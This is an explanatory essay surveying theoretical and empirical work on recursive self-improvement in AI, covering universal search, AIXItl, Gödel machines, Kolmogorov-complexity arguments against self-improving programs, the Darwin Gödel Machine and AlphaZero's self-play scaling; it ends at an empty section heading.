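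Experience can reduce the factor in particular cases. Solomonoff pointed out that a solver that has seen related problems can describe a new solution more briefly, for example by reusing parts of old ones. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, proved that the base-2 logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the amount of algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution. Each shared bit therefore halves the search time. If the data supply 60 bits of a 100-bit solution, a search that would have taken 40,000 years takes a millionth of a second.

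The solver then depends on its data as well as on a short program. Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generated the data. If that program is 50 bits long, the data can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2^50, however many examples there are. A universal solver therefore gains most from data generated by a complicated process.

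Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" and yet prove theorems, so they probably contain quite efficient general methods for guessing solutions. Such methods would need a very compact programming language, because every bit the language wastes doubles the search time. He leaves open whether the hardest of these search problems has an algorithm that no other can beat tenfold, even on an infinite subset of inputs.

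The brain is weak evidence for a *short* program, though, because it relies on a long genome and years of learning. Both supply the kind of information that makes a search fast, according to Achille and Soatto's result.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Universal search is no use if checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Marcus Hutter's algorithm avoids this by looking for proofs about programs. It starts from a correct program for the problem, which may be very slow, or from a formal specification, and runs three processes side by side:

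- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in some formal system. Whenever a proof shows that a program p always gives the right answer within a time bound t_p, it adds p to a list.
- Another 10% goes to calculating the time bounds of the listed programs for the current input x and picking the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80% goes to running that program, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better one turns up.

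Hutter proves that for every such program p, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. For large inputs, the algorithm is often only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, including programs that nobody has discovered.

Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The school method takes about 2n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and Volker Strassen's method takes on the order of n^2.81. Hutter's algorithm, given only the school method, would eventually come within a factor of five of the speed of Strassen's method, and of any faster method that has a suitable proof.

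"Eventually" means after a delay of c_p, which is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps if the shortest proof has L bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, that is more than 10^300 steps. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program for t_p). If the same problem comes up repeatedly, the algorithm needs to do the proof search only once, but even one search takes far too long.

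Hutter concludes that a long program is never necessary for speed on large enough inputs. Plugging the shortest provably correct program for a function into his algorithm adds only a fixed number of bits, and the result is as fast as any longer program, up to the factor of five and the other terms in the bound. Some strings exist that no short program can print quickly, but they don't contradict this result, because a single string has no "large enough inputs" and the algorithm's delay can be longer than any time limit of interest.

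### AIXItl

Hutter also designed an agent that acts in an unknown environment to collect rewards. His ideal version, AIXI, considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable replacement, AIXItl, that competes only with agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action.

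Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before acting, AIXItl checks every string of a chosen length L for a proof that some candidate never overestimates its reward, as AIXI would measure it, and keeps only the candidates with such proofs. Without this check, AIXItl would always choose a program that gave a huge estimate every time. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every remaining candidate for up to t steps, takes the action with the highest estimate, and observes the result.

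AIXItl can always output a valid claim at least as high as that of any candidate that passed the proof test. Its length grows only with the logarithm of l, t and L, so it is far shorter than the programs it outperforms. The set-up takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps, and each action takes up to about t × 2^l. If candidates can be up to one megabyte long, a single action may require about 10^2,400,000 program runs.

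The guarantee also doesn't cover programs that act well but have no short proof of any high claim, because AIXItl would not select them. Nobody has such a proof for any modern language model, so AIXItl might not select any of those either.

Hutter admits that intelligence could be complicated. Evolution may have used an enormous amount of computation to gather the information now in human genes, and a short program might take too long to gather it again. Adding that information to the program would help, but the program would no longer be short.

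### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can improve its own search procedure, which universal search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl can never do. Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, specifies an initial program that contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, the program's own code, the available information about the environment, and a formal measure of success called utility.

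The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than carrying on. The machine switches only when the searcher finds both, and the new program may replace any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. Carrying on would include searching for better changes, so the proof must show that waiting for another change is worse. Schmidhuber calls a change that meets this condition globally optimal. The proof also covers the effects on all later changes, so the machine needs no separate proof that it will remain good at improving itself.

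All this depends on the axioms being consistent and accurate, and even then the machine may never change. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about improvements may have no proof, and a machine with limited time may not find the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber gives an easy case in which an agent can earn rewards by pressing a lever but starts with AIXItl's long set-up phase. A short proof could show that it should stop the set-up and press the lever.

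Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could remove the constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods, which he says are typically far larger than 10^1000. In principle it could, but its original searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first improvement. That searcher runs a version of Levin's universal search over programs that write proofs, so finding the first improvement can take about 2^l times as long as running the shortest suitable program, where l is that program's length in bits.

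| Method | What its designer proved | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal search | at most a constant factor slower than any program that solves the same quickly checked problem | about 2^l for a solution program of l bits |
| Hutter's algorithm | within a factor of five of the best provable time bound, plus overheads | a delay of more than 2^L steps for a proof of L bits |
| AIXItl | justifies at least as high a claim as any candidate with a proof of L bits | more than 2^L steps at the start, then up to 2^l runs per action |
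| Gödel machine | any change it makes is better than waiting, if the axioms hold | about 2^l for a proof-writing program of l bits |

### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines whether a short program can be a universal predictor. A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always halts with a guess for the next bit. It learns an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of such a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

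Given a predictor p, the proof builds a sequence on which p is wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of what p predicts with no input, and each later bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it.

Suppose, for example, that p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, which produces another tie. The whole sequence is therefore the simple pattern 101010…, and p guesses every bit wrong.

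A program for the defeating sequence needs only p and a short loop that flips the guesses. So the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p, where c is the length of the loop. If p had a complexity of n − c or less, the sequence would have a complexity of at most n, and p would have to learn it. But p gets every bit wrong, so p must have a complexity above n − c. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the loop can output whichever bit p gives the lower probability.

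Legg also showed that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks the first of these that agrees with the data so far and copies its next bit. Programs that stop printing are eventually excluded, and the data rule out every wrong sequence among the rest. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, so for n = 1,000 the predictor has about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code.

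A simple predictor can nevertheless learn some extremely complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million coin flips followed by zeros forever. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong and everything after that right. The coin flips make the sequence complex, but the predictor never has to reproduce them. Legg's theorem applies only when a predictor must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including the one built to make that predictor fail.

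The result also holds under limits on time and memory. Running p and flipping one bit takes hardly more time or memory than running p, so a fast predictor fails on a sequence that is almost as fast to generate. But a short predictor can do very well if it gets much more time than the programs whose output it predicts. Legg describes one of fixed length that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 100 bits, that can take 6 × 10^60 steps. The sequence on which this predictor fails takes more steps to generate than the 2^n limit allows.

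Any computable limit would work in place of 2^n. The sequences that require a long predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and an AI system would hardly need to predict them. So Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a short program that learns everything of practical interest. The obstacle is the running time, as with Levin's search.

Legg's other theorem limits proof-based methods more directly. Beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all proofs until it found one and print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log n bits. But the predictor would have a complexity of about n, and for large n a program that short cannot print it. Legg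 concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### How small could a self-improving seed be?

LessWrong users debated a related question in a thread called *size of the smallest recursively self improving ai*. The user who started it thought a few bytes of the right code might in principle be enough, but cited evolution as evidence that the minimum is higher. The user argued that if a seed of a few hundred bytes existed, evolution would probably have found it in billions of years, and the results would be visible.

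Another user objected that there are 2^800 programs of 100 bytes, and that evolution finds something in a space that large only if the intermediate steps are useful too. The objection is sound, because even 10^50 random trials could cover only the programs of up to about 20 bytes. Evolution's failure to find an isolated 100-byte seed is therefore almost no evidence that such a seed doesn't exist.

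One user cited the human genome as an upper limit, much as Byrnes does. Others replied that a genome also needs a cell, a womb and a culture, and that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normally. The first user answered that these surroundings are too noisy to supply much precise information of the kind the genome does. This is hard to believe of a culture with schools and libraries, though it may be true of the womb. Several users noted that the number of bits depends on the hardware and programming language.

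The thread's author mentioned the best argument for a tiny seed: a program that tries all programs will eventually run a self-improving AI, but might take "gigayears". By the figures for universal search, it would take far longer than that unless the AI's program is extremely short. The question is therefore not very interesting without a time limit, and with one, the answer depends on how much hardware and data the seed gets. Long before this debate, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2015) quotes, John von Neumann suggested that machines that build other machines could become "explosive" above a critical size, but he doesn't give the size there.

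### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead of relying on proofs. Their system improves a coding agent made up of a language model and the Python code that sets the model's workflow and tools. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. The language model stayed fixed during the run, so the system could rewrite only the code around it.

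The system keeps an archive of agents that starts with only the original agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Low-scoring agents stay because they may lead to better ones. The lineage of the best agent on one benchmark included two changes that temporarily lowered the score.

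On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as editing individual lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

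The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest scorer from many agents on a small test favours lucky ones. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since it also comes from a subset used during the run. But most of the improvement seems real, because it carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

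To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, at least for a while. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse.

The experiment is much more practical than a Gödel machine, but it is poor evidence that a self-improving system can start from a small program. The original agent's code was short only because it relied on a large language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system couldn't change how it chose parents or managed the archive, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining the language model to future work.

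They also assumed that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will be good at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, instead judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the more recent Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in more than one domain.

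## The argument that a program cannot create a more complex successor

Some people argue that a program can't improve itself without the kind of outside help the Darwin Gödel Machine had, because it can't output anything much more complex than itself. The mathematics behind this is nearly correct, but it concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is a poor measure of ability.

### The argument

Anton Troynikov made the argument in a Twitter thread, which the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. It goes like this:

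1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every predicting program has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. To improve itself, an AI would therefore have to output a program more complex than itself, which is impossible.

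A more careful version of the argument assumes only that all programs above some level of intelligence have a complexity of at least m bits, not that every better program is more complex. A program with complexity well below m bits could then rewrite itself any number of times without reaching that level. It could print every possible string in turn, including the source code of a successor above that level, but it could not pick out that string.

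### How much complexity a program can add

Suppose a program p outputs a program q. Anyone who has a description of p can then produce q by running p. So K(q) exceeds K(p) by at most the length of the instruction "unpack this program and run it", which is the same for every p. More generally, if a deterministic program F turns x into y, then

K(y) ≤ K(x) + length of F + c

where c is a constant. If x has a complexity of 1,000 bits and F is 300 bits long, the complexity of y is at most about 1,300 bits, even if y fills a whole disk.

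A closed system (a deterministic program without input) applies the same rule over and over. One might expect n applications to add the length of the rule n times. But a description of the final state has to contain the rule only once, along with the number of times to apply it:

K(state after n steps) ≤ K(starting state) + about log₂ n + a constant for the rule

After a trillion years at a billion steps per second, log₂ n is about 95. A closed system that started with a complexity of a million bits would have gained less than 0.01 per cent, apart from the constant.

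The log n term reflects a real increase in complexity, as Peter de Blanc showed in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes his example of a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex. The claim that no machine can start a line of more complex ones is therefore not strictly true. But the increase is tiny, since a model number of one million takes 20 bits.

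### Mahoney's model

De Blanc was taking part in a discussion that Matt Mahoney had started. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence by working out for themselves how to improve. This requirement excluded genetic algorithms, which select among random changes using a test that the agents didn't choose.

Three months later Mahoney posted his own model, which *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises. In this model, a goal is a function that scores every number a program might output. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising, with no maximum, as it gets more time. Roughly speaking, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and it scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program is the first in an endless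 series in which each program can print the code of the next, which improves on it.

Anyone who has the first program and the number n can reconstruct the nth program. The nth program is therefore at most about log₂ n bits more complex than the first, or about 20 bits after a million generations. Yampolskiy concludes from this that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice.

But scores can increase without limit from one program to the next while complexity increases only slightly. Suppose the score is the number that a program outputs, and program number i outputs i times the number of steps it has run. Each program then scores higher than the one before, and the scores have no ceiling, although the programs differ only in the number i. This is de Blanc's machine, except that the model number now has a use. The example is silly, but it fits the definition of self-improvement,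 and Mahoney called his own program "rather trivial".

Yampolskiy also compares Mahoney's result with Yudkowsky's suggestion that the returns on cognitive reinvestment might be logarithmic. The two share little besides the logarithm, because Mahoney's result is about the number of bits needed to describe a program, while Yudkowsky's suggestion is about how much ability an AI gains.

In an exchange preserved in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney soon acknowledged another problem, that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that does better with more time. He wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for processes that use no outside information beyond what they had at the start. Books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers might count, but machine learning, education, evolution and economic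 development would not. On that definition, his limit doesn't apply to AI systems that learn from data, which include all the leading ones.

### More complex does not mean more capable

Yudkowsky answered the argument in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that a closed system can't gain Kolmogorov complexity (he leaves out the log n term), but argues that it can become more capable without doing so.

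He imagines a program that simulates evolution among 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the highest-scoring one. However intricate that organism looks, it is no more complex than the program that printed it. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulation, the complexity of the whole system would rise sharply, but nobody would expect the organisms to benefit.

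A part can also be far more complex than the whole that contains it. Given enough time, a program of about 100 bits can print every string of a million bits, in order. Almost every one of those strings has a complexity of about a million bits, because describing one string requires specifying which one it is. Yudkowsky applies this to the universe, supposing that its laws would fit into 500 bits. He points out that a description of the Earth alone would be much longer, because it would also have to include the Earth's location in the universe. The 500-bit figure is a guess, and it assumes that the laws also determine how the universe began, but the example of the strings doesn't depend on physics. A closed system could therefore contain an AI far more complex than the program that started the system, even though no short rule would identify that AI.

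Complexity in the everyday sense can rise without input. Aaronson and colleagues note that the universe had no complex structures at the Big Bang, has plenty now, and will have none once its black holes have evaporated.

The best case for linking complexity to ability is the halting problem. A program that can tell whether each program of up to n bits halts must itself have a complexity of about n bits. (Legg's theorem sets a similar requirement for predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.) A closed system therefore can't keep extending the range of programs it can judge. Yudkowsky agrees, but he points out that greater complexity doesn't guarantee greater ability. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a program would raise its complexity without making it any better at mathematics.

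He went too far when he wrote that he would be astonished if any 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all 50-state ones. A program can work out which programs of up to n bits halt if it stores how many of them do, which takes about n + 1 bits. It runs them all until that many have halted, and the rest never will. A 500-state machine is large enough to do something similar for 50-state machines. But only the correct number works, no general method can find it, and n + 1 random bits would almost never match it. So the extra complexity is necessary here but not sufficient.

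Yudkowsky also argues that outside input would hardly help a closed system learn mathematics. If a light in the sky flashed the answers to halting questions, a program would have to trust the light from the start, because it couldn't check an answer of "never halts". And a closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every possible experience, along with its own reactions, so it would learn no mathematics from real experience. But that is true only with unlimited computation. A system with limited computation can learn a lot of mathematics from outside, since a proof that takes years to find may take seconds to check.

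### Better programs can be shorter, and faster

The LessWrong reply to Troynikov rejects step 3 of his argument, that a better predictor must be more complex. An ideal reasoner's program could be quite short. It would need some starting assumptions, such as Solomonoff's rule that shorter programs are more likely to have produced the data, and a way to approximate the calculations. A flawed reasoner can be almost arbitrarily complex and still predict worse, because its description has to include its particular mistakes.

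One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program might store a hundred points on the ball's path and draw straight lines between them. With two 32-bit coordinates for each point, that takes 6,400 bits. Another program might calculate a parabola from the starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of gravity, which are five numbers, or 160 bits. The second program is shorter and more accurate. The first program could produce the second by fitting a curve to its stored points.

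Other commenters wondered whether Troynikov meant to start from the shortest possible program at its level. A better program could not then be shorter, because it would also reach the lower level. This repairs step 3, but only if the starting program is exactly the shortest. One commenter doubted that a seed AI written by humans, or its successor, would be close to the shortest possible.

This objection does not refute the more careful version of the argument. A closed system whose initial complexity is well below m bits will never output a program that needs m bits. But nobody knows how large m is for any interesting level of intelligence. If time is unlimited, m may be quite small, since the program for Hutter's AIXItl is far shorter than the programs it can outperform. A system can also keep improving without becoming much more complex, as long as better programs of similar complexity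 exist.

The post also points out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself has almost the same complexity after one game as after a billion, because the two versions differ only in the number of games played, which takes about 30 bits to specify. With unlimited time the two versions are equally strong, because the beginner could play the other billion games before making its first move. Within any practical time limit, the trained version is stronger. A successor that makes the same decisions a thousand times faster is also an improvement for most purposes, even if its complexity is no higher.

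Even the claim that a program can't output a more complex one fails once there is a time limit. Measured by K^t, which counts only programs that meet the limit, the output of the crossing-out search can be many times as complex as the search program, although the search takes far longer than the limit. A successor can likewise contain the results of a computation that nobody could repeat in a reasonable time. The theorem about K therefore can't rule out a more capable successor, although containing such results doesn't make a successor more capable.

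### What has to come from outside

One commenter on the post suspected that Troynikov's argument would also rule out evolution and a child's learning. It would do so only if they were closed systems, but both receive information from their surroundings, as does any useful AI. A closed system gains about 95 bits of complexity in a trillion years of computing, while a system that downloads a gigabyte can gain up to 8 billion bits in seconds. The program itself doesn't have to grow, because a universal program of fixed length can run any program in its data.

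However, a system can't work out facts that don't follow from anything it already has. If someone flips 20 coins in another room, no series of ever more intelligent successors can name the result with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, unless one of them gets some information about the coins. (The data-processing inequality in information theory is a similar result, under which processing a message can't add information about its source.)

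Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, calculates exactly how much outside information a learner needs in a simple case. A teacher secretly picks some of the last three binary digit positions, possibly none, and the learner must find out which. The learner can give the teacher any number, and the teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the digits in the chosen positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible choices, and the best question rules out half of those that remain. The learner therefore needs three answers to be sure, however it rewrites itself between questions.

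The learner can still be unsure after three answers if the questions are badly chosen. For example, the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5, so asking about all three leaves two possibilities. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 leaves only one, and the learner can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher.

Lu also tested larger versions, including one with 12 digits. Every learner needed exactly 12 answers, but some learned more from the early ones. After the most common kind of number changed, a learner with a fixed questioning program could be certain of 9% of inputs on average before it had all 12 answers. One that kept revising its program reached 50%. A simple rule that chose the best question for the current sample reached 53% and went through 65 times fewer samples. So self-revision helped this learner use its information sooner, but didn't reduce the amount it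 needed.

Although programs need observation, a successor could still improve a lot without new data. No existing system has drawn every useful conclusion from the data it has, and a better successor could draw more of them.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy offers his own proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would have been part of its solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

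The argument works only if "can't solve" means that the program would fail even with unlimited time. Suppose a program needs a year to solve each problem of some kind, but can spend a week writing a successor that needs only an hour. The first program could have solved a thousand of these problems itself, but that would have taken a thousand years. With the successor, they take about seven weeks, including the week spent writing it.

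His survey lists many other possible obstacles. The table gives some of the main ones:

| Possible obstacle | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics limits how much any computer can compute | gains without a ceiling | a very large gain below the ceiling |
| Some tasks, such as playing checkers, have a perfect solution | further gains on those tasks | gains on other tasks |
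| By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell from a program's code how it will behave | a checker that works for every possible successor | testing particular successors |
| By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness | a complete proof that the system's reasoning is reliable | changes that experiments support |
| Undetected errors may build up over the generations | safe progress without good tests | progress with good tests |

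None of these obstacles rules out a sudden gain, though physical limits do rule out unlimited gains. Yampolskiy himself notes that Rice's theorem is less of a problem for programs designed for a particular purpose.

He makes a stronger point with a compiler that speeds up programs and can be applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon stop improving. The figures are illustrative, but the worry that self-improvement will stall is reasonable, because it concerns how much each improvement helps with the next, which does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

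Yampolskiy also speculates in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will reach it and then shrink their code until they all arrive at the shortest program with that level of intelligence. If he is right, the final stage of self-improvement would make programs simpler, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system must become more complex to improve.

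### Self-revision and computability

In Lu's main theorem about self-revision, a system has unlimited time and memory and can consult an outside source of answers, such as a database or another model. Lu proves that however the system revises itself, it can settle only those questions that some ordinary program with access to the same source could settle.

The proof simulates the whole process on a single machine. It treats the system's problem solver, its tests and the code that designs its improvements as data, and updates them just as the system would. If the system eventually gives the right answer for every input, so does the simulator. The proof still works if the system rewrites its own rewriting procedure, so more levels of self-improvement make no difference. In particular, no such system can solve the halting problem for programs that consult the same source as the system.

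Only access to a more powerful source can extend the range of questions a program can answer. A finite file of training answers isn't enough, because an ordinary program could include the file. But an agent that passes its questions to a more powerful source can answer new ones even if its own code stays the same.

Lu stresses that none of this limits practical improvement. A system with a slow method for some question could store the answers it works out, and so answer more and more inputs immediately while staying within its original range. The theorem would matter for forecasts of AI if superhuman science or engineering required solving the halting problem, and nobody has given a good reason to think it does.

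### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann thought that machines above a critical size could build machines more complicated than themselves, while those below it would build simpler ones. He explained "complication" as "the potentiality to do things" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). This is much closer to ability than to Kolmogorov complexity.

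He never defined the threshold precisely, but he connected it with self-reproduction. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor, which can build any machine from a description, a copier, a controller, and a tape that describes the other three parts. It floats among a practically unlimited supply of spare parts and works as follows:

1. The copier makes two copies of the tape.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
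3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses the tape both as instructions and as text to copy, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Programmers use the same trick to write a quine, a program that prints its own source code and can be as short as one line in Python.

Von Neumann's view is compatible with the limit on Kolmogorov complexity. An exact copy adds no complexity. The constructor can build something far more complex than itself if it receives a long enough tape, but the complexity comes from the tape. Random changes to the tape also add bits, and if the machines compete, the useful changes tend to spread. Mahoney would not have counted that as self-improvement, because both the changes and the selection come from outside.

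Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a similar threshold for AI. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if its initial program can simulate its own code, evaluate the result and change the code accordingly. Such programs exist, because Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its transformed version. A program can therefore work with its own complete source code and simulate it for a limited number of steps. This answers one of Yampolskiy's worries, that a system trying to model itself would face an endless series of models within models.

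This threshold is very low as a minimum program length, because the self-reference takes only about a line of code. Most programs above it would be useless, since a program's usefulness depends on how well it evaluates and changes its code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that crossing the threshold does not guarantee improvement. They also argue that current language models fall short of it, because there is no evidence so far that these models have full access to their own workings.

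AI systems probably do not need such access. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved without it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discount this example because the system depended on external benchmarks. The objection is fair if the question is whether a program can improve entirely by itself, but AI developers have no reason to do without outside tests.

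## Training on self-generated data

An AI system can sometimes learn without outside data, though it may still need an outside test. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached a superhuman level at chess without seeing any human games. Proof search also needs no observations, because the axioms determine which proofs are valid. Language models that learn only from their own writing, however, tend to get worse.

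### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose settings are random. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

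1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore. It then picks a move, favouring those it explored most.
2. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules as −1, 0 or 1.
3. AlphaZero adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the final scores, and its move probabilities move closer to the choices that came out of the search.
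4. The next games use the adjusted network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can improve by imitating them. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The final scores keep the estimates from drifting, because a position that the network overrates will keep leading to lost games.

Besides the rules, the designers supplied little more than an encoding for boards and moves, the typical number of legal moves (used to set the amount of random exploration) and a maximum game length.

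| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Earlier program | Time to overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |

These runs used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network. In the 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report only 16 training chips and a much longer run for Go, at 13 days. They also report that AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

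The training times were short, but the runs used a lot of computation. One chip would need more than two years to do what 5,000 chips did in four hours. If each chip worked on one move at a time, at the stated 40 milliseconds per move, the nine-hour chess run had time for about 4 billion moves and 3 trillion simulations.

### Where the network's knowledge comes from

A short program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and a fixed random seed can reproduce AlphaZero's trained network. The network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it consists of tens of millions of numbers, and by this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

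Finzi and colleagues include AlphaZero among their puzzles about information, along with synthetic training data and mathematicians who discover theorems by reasoning from axioms. They argue that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules and would gain nothing from AlphaZero's trained network, but a chess player with a laptop gains the results of trillions of simulations that the laptop could not repeat in a lifetime. Epiplexity, their own measure of learnable structure, accounts for the observer's time limit, so computation alone can increase it.

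This is a good answer to the argument that a system can't improve without new data. It doesn't show how much a given amount of computation improves the system, or whether the improvement ever stops.

### Playing strength and computation

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured both with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this because the board can be any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against each other.

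Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent therefore wins roughly two games in three. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, because the player with twice the computation would hold two thirds of the numbers. Hex players may likewise be drawing from a pool of strategies that grows with computation, though Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

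The gains stop at perfect play. On a 9×9 board, training on one gaming graphics card reached that level in just under three hours. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed to do better than random moves by four. If the factor of seven held up to a 19×19 board, the same card would need almost 100,000 years, though 19×19 is far larger than the boards Jones tested.

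Jones had wondered whether playing strength would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly found a key insight, but it didn't on any board size. Later results for other games look similar, even though Hex has unusually simple rules. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) covers Connect Four and Pentago, and finds that multiplying the computation by a fixed factor multiplies playing strength by a fixed factor. (Strength here is defined so that a player with three times its opponent's strength wins three games in four.) According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), this regularity lets researchers predict how much computation a given level of play will take.

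A program can also make up for less training by computing more during play. In Jones's experiments, a player with ten times as much training could search about one-fifteenth as much during a game without getting weaker.

These results matter for Good's argument that better machines would design still better ones. AlphaZero contains a feedback loop, since a better network improves the search that trains the next network. But in Hex the loop didn't speed up. A 500-point gain from good to very good took ten times as much computation as a 500-point gain from poor to fair. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish within an afternoon because thousands of chips worked at once. However, the learning procedure never changed, so we can't tell from these experiments what would happen if a system could also improve that procedure.

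### The data-processing inequality

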